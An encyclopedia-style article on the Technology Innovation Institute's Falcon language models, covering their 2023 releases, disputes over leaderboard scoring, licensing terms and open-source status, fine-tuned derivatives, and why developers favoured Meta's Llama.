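# Falcon's influence on open-weight AI and the debate over openness

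## Falcon among the open-weight models of 2023

Falcon is a family of large language models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi that the emirate's government funds. In 2023 TII let anyone download three of these models, and Falcon models twice took first place in a widely followed public ranking.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. It produces sentences by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with GPT-4, or publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights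 anyone can download and run, whatever else the developer withholds.

Most published weights belong to base models, which are trained only to predict text. Turning a base model into a chat assistant requires further training on examples of instructions and good replies. Anyone who has the weights can do this, or train the model on other text such as legal documents or Italian prose. The result is called a fine-tuned derivative. The rankings disputed in 2023 mostly concerned base models.

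TII, founded in 2020, is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. By March 2023, TII employed more than 600 people, according to Middle East AI News' *Can UAE-built Falcon rival global AI models?* The unit behind Falcon had already built Noor, a large Arabic language model.

### From LLaMA to Falcon-180B

Meta began the year's releases on 24 February, when *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta licensed them for noncommercial research and said it would decide case by case who received the weights. In early March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, and copies spread quickly. CyberScoop judged that the leak had made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that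 Meta said it would continue sharing its research.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII, 2023) announced Falcon on 15 March without making it available to download. It described a "proprietary LLM" of 40 billion parameters that companies and governments could run on their own premises, and claimed that the model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 with 75 percent of the training compute. In late May, TII published the weights of the 7-billion and 40-billion-parameter models for research and commercial use. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute launches open source Falcon 40B AI model* presented the release as a sign of the emirate's commitment to collaboration. On 31 May, TII also dropped its claim to royalties and adopted Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to the announcement in AIwire's *Technology Innovation Institute’s Falcon 40B Spearheads Open-Source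 AI Movement, Removes Royalty Barriers* (2023).

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July and made it, including its weights, free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). TII followed with Falcon-180B on 6 September, under its own licence.

Falcon-40B owed much of the attention it received to timing. In June 2023, a company that wanted to run a strong language model on its own servers had few lawful choices. LLaMA had leaked online, but its licence still ruled out commercial use, while Falcon-40B could be used in commercial products. That advantage over Meta's models lasted 48 days, from the end of Falcon-40B's royalties to the release of Llama 2. VentureBeat's *Facebook parent Meta unveils Llama 2 open source AI model* contrasted Llama 2 with its research-only predecessor on this point. Perhaps the closest alternative for a business was MPT-30B, from the American company MosaicML. Meta's researchers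 later tested both models for *Llama 2* (2023), and Falcon-40B scored higher in six of eight groups of tests. It led by 55.4 to 46.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but MPT-30B was far better at writing code.

### What TII trained, and on what

The three models differ considerably in scale. The figures below come from *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023), TII's own technical account.

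| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | A100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 730 | 384 |
| Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2,800 | 384 |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 43,500 | up to 4,096 |

A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, and its estimates closely match TII's numbers. For Falcon-180B, 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 43,750 petaflop/s-days. Falcon-180B, the largest model, therefore took more than fifteen times the compute of Falcon-40B.

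TII trained all three on Amazon's cloud, using A100s, AI processors made by the American company Nvidia. Amazon advertised the connection in June 2023, as CXO Insight Middle East's *Falcon 40B Takes Flight* (2023) reported. At TII, Almazrouei and colleagues started writing their own training code and data pipeline in August 2022 and began training in December. They designed the code to cope with the fairly slow connections between Amazon's machines. Falcon-180B used about 7 million chip-hours, according to The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023), or 71 days with all 4,096 chips running.

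Size also determined who could use the models. Falcon-7B runs on a good laptop. Falcon-180B needs at least 400 gigabytes of memory, according to the model card in the Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon-180B*. Almazrouei and colleagues suggest running it on a server with eight A100s.

### Was Falcon-40B the best open model?

On 29 May, TII announced in *UAE’s Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) that Falcon-40B ranked first in the world, ahead of LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter version. The claim rested on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models for download, ranked open-weight models by their average score on four automatic tests. Besides MMLU, the tests were ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a scene) and TruthfulQA (whether a model answers truthfully). *The Batch*, a newsletter, reported in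 *Falcon Ascends* that Falcon had "edged out" LLaMA.

Users soon noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores on the leaderboard were far below those in Meta's paper, and they raised this with Hugging Face in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*. Hugging Face's investigation, published as *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, found that three programs for scoring MMLU were in circulation. All three gave a model the same four-option questions, each preceded by five solved examples, but they differed slightly in the wording of the prompt and greatly in what they counted as an answer.

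The original program, from the Berkeley group that created MMLU, compares only the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. It takes the most probable letter as the answer, even if the model gives some other token a higher probability.

HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, is stricter because it treats the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary as the answer. If that token is "Zygote" and the right answer is A, the model gets no point, even if A is the most probable of the four letters.

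The leaderboard used a third program, the January 2023 version of the Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. It scores each option as a complete string, letter and text together, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". For an option made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the score is

log P(t₁ | question) + log P(t₂ | question, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

and the option with the highest total wins. Every term is negative or zero, so long options tend to lose unless the program also divides by the number of tokens. The wording of an option affects its score here, whereas in the Berkeley program the model has only to favour the right letter.

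Hugging Face ran the same models through all three. (LLaMA-30B is the model that Meta calls 33B.)

| MMLU score, percent | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-30B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, January 2023 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 52.7 | 35.0 |
| Original (Berkeley) | 63.6 | 58.4 | 55.8 | 25.4 |
| HELM (Stanford) | 63.7 | 58.3 | 57.1 | 27.8 |

Falcon-40B leads only in the top row. On the other two methods it also trails LLaMA-30B, a smaller model. Falcon-7B scores 35 percent on the harness, but on the original method it does no better than the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The harness raised the scores of the weakest models and lowered those of the strongest, which narrowed the gaps between models and made the order at the top less reliable.

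On MMLU, Falcon-40B led LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points (52.7 to 48.8) when scored with the harness, but trailed by 7.8 points (55.8 to 63.6) under the original method. Switching to the original method therefore moves the MMLU gap by 11.7 points in LLaMA's favour. Because MMLU was one of the four tests averaged for the overall ranking, the gap in the average moves by a quarter of that, about 2.9 points, which would have erased any smaller Falcon lead.

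The scoring rule may not have been the only cause of LLaMA's deficit. Participants in the thread also pointed to a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, which seemed to affect only LLaMA. One of them estimated that a later version of the software would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by around five points on average. It is unclear how much each problem contributed to the deficit. Another user offered an unsound correction, citing a separate program that gave Falcon-40B only 49 on MMLU. A reply rejected that score because the program made the models generate answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the options.

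EleutherAI's contributors rewrote the MMLU part of the harness to match the original method. Hugging Face then reran all the models and closed the thread, saying the leaderboard now showed the correct results. In July, Llama 2 70B led the base models, followed by LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B, then Falcon-40B, according to Turing Post's *A Deep Dive Into LLaMA, Falcon, Llama 2* (2023).

Results from outside the leaderboard support the corrected order. In the tests for *Llama 2*, Falcon-40B scored below both LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-33B in all eight groups. It trailed LLaMA-65B narrowly on commonsense reasoning (69.2 to 70.7) and badly on mathematics (12.6 to 30.8). Meta was testing a competitor's model, which is a reason for caution, but it credited Falcon with the better of Meta's own result and any published one. A fairer objection is that LLaMA-65B took more than twice as much compute to train, about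 6,300 petaflop/s-days to Falcon-40B's 2,800 by the six-operations rule. But LLaMA-33B took only about 3,200, so compute hardly explains its lead.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, giving more weight to the most informative tests. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to particular tests. Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B* lists the model at 91 points and LLaMA at 102. TII's claim is defensible if "open" means open to commercial use, which excludes LLaMA. As a claim about capability among all downloadable models, it depended on a scoring method that Hugging Face soon replaced.

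### Falcon-180B and its rivals

Falcon-180B returned TII to first place among base models in September, this time on the corrected leaderboard, with a score of 68.74 to Llama 2 70B's 67.35. Weights & Biases' *Falcon 180B* called this "comfortably above" Llama 2, while The Decoder described it as "just ahead". The Decoder's description seems closer, since the gain was 1.39 points for a model that had more than two and a half times the parameters of Llama 2 and, by TII's own count, used four times the compute. Epoch AI's index also puts the two nearly level, with 107 points in its *Falcon-180B* and 106 in its *Llama 2-70B*.

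The Technology Innovation Institute (2023) placed Falcon-180B "just behind" GPT-4 and on a par with PaLM-2 Large, the Google model that then powered the chatbot Bard. The comparison with PaLM-2 Large has decent support. Almazrouei and colleagues measured an average of 77.1 for Falcon-180B over a broad set of language tasks, against Google's published 77.5 for PaLM-2 Large. Falcon-180B was ahead on several commonsense tests and well behind on two sets of reading and inference problems.

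The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker, on TII's own numbers:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon-180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 |
| HellaSwag | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande (commonsense) | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 85.2 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 48.1 | 35.4 | 67.0 |

Falcon-180B nearly matched GPT-4 on Winogrande. On MMLU it scored 0.6 points above the older GPT-3.5 and almost 16 below GPT-4, and on code it scored below both. It could be described as "just behind" GPT-4 in rank, but the gap between them was large.

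Almazrouei and colleagues openly report that prompt format affected TII's test results too. On OpenBookQA, a science test, Falcon-180B scored 47.6 when the prompt left out the list of options and 76.4 when it included the list. They used the higher score to show a lead over Llama 2 70B, which scored 60.2 in Meta's paper. The two scores may well come from different prompt formats, so the 16-point gap is poor evidence that Falcon-180B is the better model.

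Nathan Lambert, a researcher who disclosed that he had helped with the leaderboard in its early days, discussed Falcon-180B that autumn in *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, published in Interconnects. He was answering critics who thought the ranking misled people, and he partly blamed developers who call a model unequivocally good after "just nudging out the top spot". Falcon-180B was his most recent example. He considered it important for its size and very good at chat, though it had seen little code or mathematics in training. He criticized TII's messaging, reporting that the model's developers had a much more complicated picture of it than the announcement conveyed.

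Lambert recommended reading the leaderboard alongside the Chatbot Arena, where people compare the replies of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In a November 2023 copy of the Arena's table on Hugging Face (2023), the chat version of Falcon-180B is rated 1031 and that of Llama 2 70B is rated 1072, although Falcon had the higher MMLU score. A difference of 41 points means that Llama 2 would win about 56 percent of votes between the two. The votes are weak evidence about the base models, however, because Meta had collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons of replies to train its chat versions, while Almazrouei and colleagues concentrated on the base models and left most such work for later.

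## Whether Falcon counted as open source

TII released its 2023 models under three sets of terms, only one of which was an open-source licence. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves software licences, sets the usual standard for that label. Under its standard for AI systems, anyone must be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

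### From royalties to Apache 2.0

TII adapted the first Falcon licence, dated May 2023, from Apache 2.0 and warned in an opening note that it differed from other "open source" licences (TII, 2023). Research use was free. Anyone who expected revenue from a Falcon model had to apply to TII in writing. If TII agreed, it set a royalty, 10 percent by default, on the user's earnings from the model above $1 million a year.

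One of the less conspicuous clauses counted any model trained on Falcon's output as a derivative work, even if it shared no weights with Falcon. A company therefore could not avoid the royalty by using Falcon to write training examples for its own smaller model. Another clause required noncommercial users who offered a derivative to others to apply the same licence and supply the source, which TII defined to include training datasets. TII did not take on this duty itself and released Falcon "in Object form only", meaning the finished weights.

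The Abu Dhabi Media Office announced that Falcon-40B was open source for research and commercial use, without mentioning royalties. This was inaccurate because commercial users had to ask permission first and might then have to pay.

That licence lasted about a week. TII moved the model to Apache 2.0 on 31 May, and in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) it described the change as a response to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". It expected users to start projects faster and manage licences more easily, and it hoped to strengthen the UAE's position as a leader in AI. It also cited access to patents, although the first licence had already granted that, free of charge to noncommercial users. As a government-funded institute that wanted its model widely used, TII probably gave up little by dropping the royalty, which applied only to products earning more than $1 million.

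Almazrouei and colleagues list Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B under Apache 2.0. Anyone may use, modify and sell the models for any purpose, as long as they include the licence and notices with any copies they pass on. TII cannot withdraw that permission from versions it has already released.

### The Falcon-180B licence

In September, TII (2023) returned to a licence of its own for Falcon-180B. The licence requires no royalty for ordinary commercial use and no longer treats models trained on Falcon's output as derivative works, but it adds restrictions on hosting and on how people use the model.

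Under the hosting clause, companies need a separate licence from TII to offer shared access to Falcon-180B, or to a fine-tuned version, through an API (an interface that lets other developers' programs send requests to a model). Products that only use the model in the background are exempt. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that companies may build and sell such products, and that cloud providers may rent out machines on which a customer runs its own copy.

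The other restriction is a use policy. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbids people to use the model:

- in any way that breaks the law;
- to exploit or harm minors or other living beings;
- to produce or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others;
- to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others.

Users had to accept the policy before downloading the model, and anyone who passes the model on must bind the recipients to it. TII may change the policy at any time, and users are responsible for checking its website for the current version.

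This last provision drew the sharpest complaints on Hugging Face's discussion pages. The thread *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* included complaints that TII had gone back to restrictive licensing after a successful open-source launch, and that it could shut down a successful business by adding one line to the policy, which made the terms "even worse than the first Falcon 40B license". In *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, wrh00 read the clause the same way and speculated that TII might bring back royalties once people were comfortable with the model.

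The licence's text supports the worry about the use policy better than the worry about royalties. TII grants an "irrevocable" copyright licence but makes it subject to a use policy that TII can rewrite without any stated limit. However, a separate clause makes the licence royalty-free for everyone except hosting companies, so TII could hardly introduce a general royalty through the use policy.

### One start-up under each licence

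Suppose that a start-up sells a chatbot built on Falcon and earns $3 million from it in a year.

| Terms | Permission needed? | Owed to TII | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First licence, May 2023 | Yes | $200,000 at the default rate | Report revenue every year; credit TII in public statements about the product |
| Apache 2.0 | No | Nothing | Pass on the licence and notices with copies of the model |
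| Falcon-180B licence | No | Nothing | Obey the current use policy; credit TII in public statements about the product |

The $200,000 is 10 percent of the $2 million above the threshold. Under the first licence, TII could also have set a different rate or refused permission altogether. Under the Falcon-180B licence, the start-up's obligations depend on what it sells. If its customers are developers who send their own requests to the model through an API, it needs a hosting licence, on whatever terms TII offers.

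Start-ups could use Llama 2 for free. Meta's licence required separate permission only from companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out. Meta therefore restricted companies by size, while TII restricted them by line of business. A five-person company could sell API access to Llama 2, but needed TII's permission to sell access to Falcon-180B. A social network with a billion users could build Falcon-180B into its app without asking TII, but needed Meta's permission to do the same with Llama 2.

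The think tank Open Future describes both limits as anti-competitive in *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023). It notes that Amazon, whose cloud TII had used for training, offered Falcon-180B to its own customers and did not seem bound by the hosting clause. Open Future infers that the clause can be seen as protecting Amazon's position, but acknowledges that no information about the partnership was public. TII may simply have given Amazon the separate licence that the clause provides for.

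### The argument over use restrictions

Open Future also accuses TII of adding to the confusion over what "open source" means. TII described Falcon-180B as "open access", a term that normally refers to academic publishing, while presenting its models more generally as open source. The hosting clause and the use policy each disqualify the licence as open source. Open Future nonetheless wants people to judge the two separately, because it sees a much better case for restricting harmful uses than for restricting competitors.

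The case for restricting use is that a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, but a licence condition at least gives the developer a legal claim against someone who uses the model for harassment. Licensees must pass the condition on, so it also covers people who build on the model. Open Future regards such conditions as a vital innovation in licensing and a way of balancing sharing against risk. Without them, some developers might not publish their weights at all.

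The case against the use policy is partly practical. A licence is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to break the law, and TII cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. Honest users have to work out what the policy means. Read literally, the ban on disparaging others could cover satire or a harsh restaurant review, and the ban on harming living beings could cover a pest-control company's customer service.

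There is also an objection of principle, since open source means use for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, treats responsible development and regulation as a separate conversation, and adds that its definition does not prevent developers from following ethical principles. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) place much of the responsibility for safety on the system around a model, where a company can add safeguards such as content moderation. The paper's co-authors include people from both TII and the Open Source Initiative. Their approach suits companies that sell products to the public, but does little about someone who runs the bare weights at home.

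TII's four prohibitions are mild and probably make little difference to safety or ordinary business. TII's power to change them is harder to defend, because a fixed list would have given it the same legal claim against harassment without exposing every user to later additions.

### What TII published and what it withheld

Basdevant and colleagues distinguish the parts of a model, such as its weights and data, from the licence attached to each part. This distinction matters even for Falcon-40B, because Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights over its weights but none over anything TII did not publish.

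TII published the weights of all three models, a long technical paper and part of RefinedWeb, the filtered web text that made up most of the training data. The published part contains 600 billion of RefinedWeb's roughly 5 trillion tokens, or 12 percent. Falcon-180B was trained on almost six times as many tokens as TII released.

Almazrouei and colleagues do not list the training code, the rest of RefinedWeb, or the curated and conversational text that TII added to it among TII's releases. They describe the code, called Gigatron, in detail and include samples of pseudocode. An expert could use these to write a similar program, but not to rerun or check TII's own. Outsiders can therefore run, fine-tune and test Falcon, but they cannot repeat its training or search all of its training data.

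The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires developers to publish not only the weights but also the code that prepared the data, the training code and all the training data they can legally share. They must describe the rest of the data in detail. While drafting the definition, the Initiative asked volunteers to test it on 13 systems. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2 and Grok were among those that failed. The Initiative placed Falcon between these groups, writing that it "would probably pass" if TII changed its legal terms.

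That verdict deserves little weight. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, two volunteers from other organisations reviewed Falcon without TII's help. Reviewers of most systems could not find all the documents they needed and left many blanks. The Initiative does not specify which Falcon model they examined and stresses that the results are not certifications.

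The verdict is also hard to reconcile with what TII had released. If the volunteers examined Falcon-40B, its weights already had an approved licence. If they examined Falcon-180B, it would still have lacked training code even with better legal terms. The missing data is less clearly an obstacle, because the definition lets developers withhold text they cannot legally share.

### Later Falcon licences and K2 Horizon

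TII licensed its later models more like Falcon-180B than Falcon-40B. Its *Terms and Conditions* (2024) for Falcon 2, released that May, are again a modified Apache licence with a use policy that TII can change, but the opening note omits the earlier warning that hosted services may need a separate licence. For Falcon 3, released in December, TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) repeats the four prohibitions. TII released Falcon-H1 in May 2025 under what it calls the Falcon LLM License.

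The European Open Source AI Index, which has support from the Dutch Research Council, assesses Falcon-H1 item by item in *Falcon*, an entry dated September 2025. It records that TII published the weights, a thorough model card, a paper and a description of its hardware. It found no training code, no datasheet (a standard form describing the data) and no peer-reviewed paper, and it describes the licence as "not an open license". It also reports that TII released only a small sample of the training data, but the quotation it cites is about the 2023 models and does not establish what went into Falcon-H1.

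Another Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), has promised to release considerably more. On 3 September 2026, it launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and announced the release of their weights, training data, code and methods (MBZUAI, 2026). The licence is Apache 2.0, according to Middle East AI News. The release also includes checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, so researchers can study how a model's abilities develop. Eric Xing, who founded the institute behind K2 Horizon, told Reuters that he wanted to show policymakers that openness and competitive performance are compatible, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

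At launch, MBZUAI had not yet released everything it had announced. In the model card in *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF*, it promised to publish the training code and the "data/recipe". *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* listed even the final weights of the 32-billion-parameter model as still to come. Intermediate checkpoints for the 7-billion-parameter model were already available, according to *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*.

The technology site tbreak described the plan as releasing "data-construction recipes or training data", which would allow the institute to publish only instructions for rebuilding some of the data. Instructions are less useful than the text itself, because web pages disappear and a dataset rebuilt later will not be identical. However, an earlier model in the K2 line gives some reason to expect the institute to follow through. For K2-Think-V2, released in January 2026, the European Open Source AI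 Index lists an Apache 2.0 licence and links to both the training data and the code.

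## What developers built with Falcon

TII's release of Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B mainly gave other developers a starting point. TII's model card, *Falcon-7B*, advises further fine-tuning for most uses. The Apache 2.0 licence let anyone fine-tune the models and sell the result. The volunteer project OpenAssistant had a chat version of Falcon-40B online within a week of the licence change.

### How developers make a derivative

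A developer first downloads the base model's weights from Hugging Face and collects example conversations, often tens of thousands, that pair requests with good replies. The developer puts these into one format, with markers showing who is speaking, and trains the model to predict the replies, much as TII trained it to predict web text. Finally, the developer uploads the new weights to Hugging Face with a model card, a page describing the data, licence and known faults.

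Memory is the main obstacle to building with Falcon-40B. Each of its 40 billion weights takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, so storing them takes 80 gigabytes, or 20 gigabytes at 4 bits. Training all the weights takes far more memory, because the program also stores the direction in which to change each weight, running averages of past changes and a more precise copy of the weight. A common estimate is 16 bytes per weight.

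| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Training every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 112 GB |
| Falcon-40B | 80 GB | 20 GB | 640 GB |
| Falcon-180B | 360 GB | 90 GB | 2,880 GB |

Actual memory requirements are somewhat higher. TII's *Falcon-40B-Instruct* recommends 85 to 100 gigabytes of memory to run the model at a reasonable speed, and Ollama's *alfred:40b* lists a 4-bit derivative of Falcon-40B as a 24-gigabyte file.

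Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the extra memory that training requires by freezing the original weights and training a small added set. Falcon-40B contains weight matrices of size 8,192 × 8,192. LoRA replaces such a matrix W with W + BA, where B is 8,192 × r and A is r × 8,192. If r is 8, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.2 percent of the 67 million in W. The training program stores gradients and their running averages only for B and A.

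*QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) combined this method with 4-bit storage. It keeps the frozen weights at 4 bits and converts them back to 16 bits only for calculations. This made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. The paper came out in May 2023, the same month as Falcon-40B's weights.

With these methods, a hobbyist could fine-tune Falcon-7B. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) puts the memory needed to tune LLaMA-7B this way at about 12 gigabytes, and Falcon-7B is about the same size. Falcon-40B required a modest amount of rented hardware. AWS's *Interactively fine-tune Falcon-40B and other LLMs on Amazon SageMaker Studio notebooks* shows how to tune it to summarise chat messages on one machine with four mid-range processors, training 0.26 percent of the parameters.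 Lambda's *Fine-tuning Falcon LLM 7B/40B* reports a speed of 1.1 examples per second on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, one pass over 16,000 examples takes about four hours.

Falcon-180B was too large for most individuals to run, since even its 4-bit weights do not fit on one 80-gigabyte A100. *Fine-tune Falcon 180B with DeepSpeed ZeRO, LoRA & Flash Attention* describes training LoRA weights for it in 153 minutes on a server with eight of these chips. That is about 20 chip-hours, compared with the 7 million TII used for the original training, a ratio of about 1 to 340,000. (The tutorial gives a ratio of 3.5 million, but it compares TII's chip-hours with the elapsed hours of the fine-tuning run.) A company could easily afford this. Training all the model's weights would have required at least 36 A100s.

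### Six Falcon derivatives

All six of these models carry the Apache 2.0 licence.

TII made Falcon-40B-Instruct as a ready-to-use chat model. TII trained it on 150 million tokens from Baize, a collection of conversations in which ChatGPT wrote both sides, mixed with 5 percent RefinedWeb text. TII advised anyone building their own chat model to start from the base model instead.

OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT MIX Model* lists about 88,000 training examples. The project's volunteers wrote almost 30,000 of them, in many languages, and others covered programming, school mathematics and questions about Wikipedia articles. The upload history in OpenAssistant's *falcon-40b-sft-mix-1226* (2023) shows that the model had been uploaded by 5 June.

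Nomic AI built a chatbot by fine-tuning Falcon-7B on assistant conversations that included word problems, code, poems and stories. Training took about 12 hours on eight A100 GPUs, according to the company's *Model Card for GPT4All-Falcon*. The chatbot averaged 65.2 on seven commonsense tests, the same as Falcon-7B. Fine-tuning of this kind mostly changes how a model responds and adds little knowledge.

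The American company H2O.ai trained Falcon-40B on OpenAssistant's English conversations using H2O LLM Studio, its own tool for fine-tuning models without writing code. Candel, McKinney and colleagues write in *H2O Open Ecosystem for State-of-the-art Large Language Models* that the wider project, h2oGPT, aims to strengthen open alternatives to closed models.

LightOn, a French company, went further with Alfred, which it released in July 2023. LightOn trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. LightOn's *Model Card for Alfred-40B-0723* lists public datasets along with prompts that the company's staff had rated as top quality, and gives the hardware as 128 A100s. It also reports that Alfred became significantly worse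 at arithmetic and tended to answer short English greetings in Spanish. According to LightOn's announcement, the company used Alfred in Paradigm, its platform for businesses.

The sixth model is Falcon-40B trained on an "uncensored" version of WizardLM, a set of instructions and replies. The model's maker removed replies that contained "alignment / moralizing". QuixiAI's *WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40b* says the intent was to let others add any sort of alignment separately. It warns that the model has no guardrails and that users are responsible for what they do with it, as they would be with a knife or a car.

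TII had recommended that users develop guardrails but could not make them do so. Falcon-40B was a base model, so whoever fine-tuned it decided what it would refuse, and the maker of the uncensored version did not have to break a safeguard. TII also could not withdraw the uncensored version. Another user, maddes8cht, published compressed copies as small as 17.4 gigabytes in *ehartford-WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-40b-gguf*, and these would survive if the original disappeared.

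### How widely people used them

Hugging Face's records are a poor basis for counting Falcon derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, arranged 1.86 million models into family trees using tags in which developers identify the parent model. The cards for Falcon-40B-Instruct and Alfred lack that tag, so a count based on it would miss both. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses the same kind of data, with 3.02 million recorded links, but identifies model families by name. Names can also mislead, since the most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, an image filter unrelated to TII.

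Downloads are more informative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Its rankings count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, because old software keeps fetching models that nobody is really using. The United Arab Emirates is not among the top ten countries, although tenth place required only 0.4 percent of downloads over the whole period and 0.2 percent among models created in the final year.

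These shares understate Falcon's place among language models because they cover every kind of model, including small image and text classifiers that programs download constantly. They also leave out other sites, such as Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers and shows a count of 94,000 for Alfred. Falcon's share was still small for a family that had twice led the best-known ranking of open-weight models.

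Interest in the 2023 derivatives did not last. Later snapshots of their Hugging Face pages show 355 downloads in a month for GPT4All-Falcon, 15 for OpenAssistant's model and 8 for the uncensored WizardLM. TII's model card for Falcon-180B shows 60.

### Why more developers chose Llama

Meta's models had a head start of about three months, which developers used to build on them. In the results table that Nomic AI published with GPT4All-Falcon, twelve of the models are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA and only one, Nomic AI's own, is a version of Falcon. Nomic AI chose which models to include, but the table shows how much work on LLaMA already existed in mid-2023. Developers had also built tools for LLaMA. Many people ran compressed models on ordinary computers with llama.cpp, a program first written for LLaMA. Hugging Face's *Open Assistant's Falcon 40B SFT MIX GGML* includes instructions to compile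 a separate program for Falcon.

Early versions of Falcon also relied on non-standard code. To load them, users had to run Python files from the model's page on their own machines, which is a security risk. Hugging Face's hosted service did not support models with custom code, so GPT4All-Falcon was not available there. Hugging Face later added Falcon to its standard software library, so the problem can explain a slow start better than a lasting gap.

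Falcon's Apache 2.0 licence should have helped it, at least until Llama 2 arrived, though probably more with companies than with hobbyists. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to carry more permissive licences than their parent models, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms, and they suggest that the preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply. If hobbyists were already ignoring LLaMA's research-only terms, Falcon's licence gave them little reason to switch. Companies did have a reason, but Llama 2 soon removed most of it. The h2oGPT family eventually reached 70 billion parameters, which matches the largest Llama 2 model but no Falcon model.

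Falcon's range of model sizes was a more lasting disadvantage. Llama 2 came with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the 13-billion version needs about 6.5 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card, while the 70-billion version needs about 35 gigabytes and fits on one 48-gigabyte processor. Falcon had no model between 7 and 40 billion parameters, and its best, Falcon-180B, required a server. Since Falcon-180B scored only slightly higher than Llama 2 70B, few developers had reason to pay for the extra hardware. Meta's head start and more convenient sizes probably explain most of the gap, and its regular releases after 2023 kept developers from seeking alternatives.

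### Smaller and Arabic models

Abu Dhabi tried to use funding to build the community that Falcon lacked. In early 2024, the Advanced Technology Research Council announced a Falcon Foundation and $300 million to develop open-source models. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* compared the plan to the Linux Foundation's support for the Linux operating system. The article argued that Abu Dhabi had three advantages: ample money, a government that wanted to run AI on its own systems and could be Falcon's first big customer, and a better position than commercial rivals to win over other governments. It also warned that top rankings "come and go" and that Falcon would need the backing of major technology suppliers.

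TII followed Falcon-180B with smaller models. Falcon 2 had 11 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon 3 had 10 billion. The 7-billion version of Falcon 3 handles English, French, Spanish and Portuguese and accepts up to 32,000 tokens of input, according to NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct*. Models of this size are far cheaper to train than Falcon-180B, and many more people can run them.

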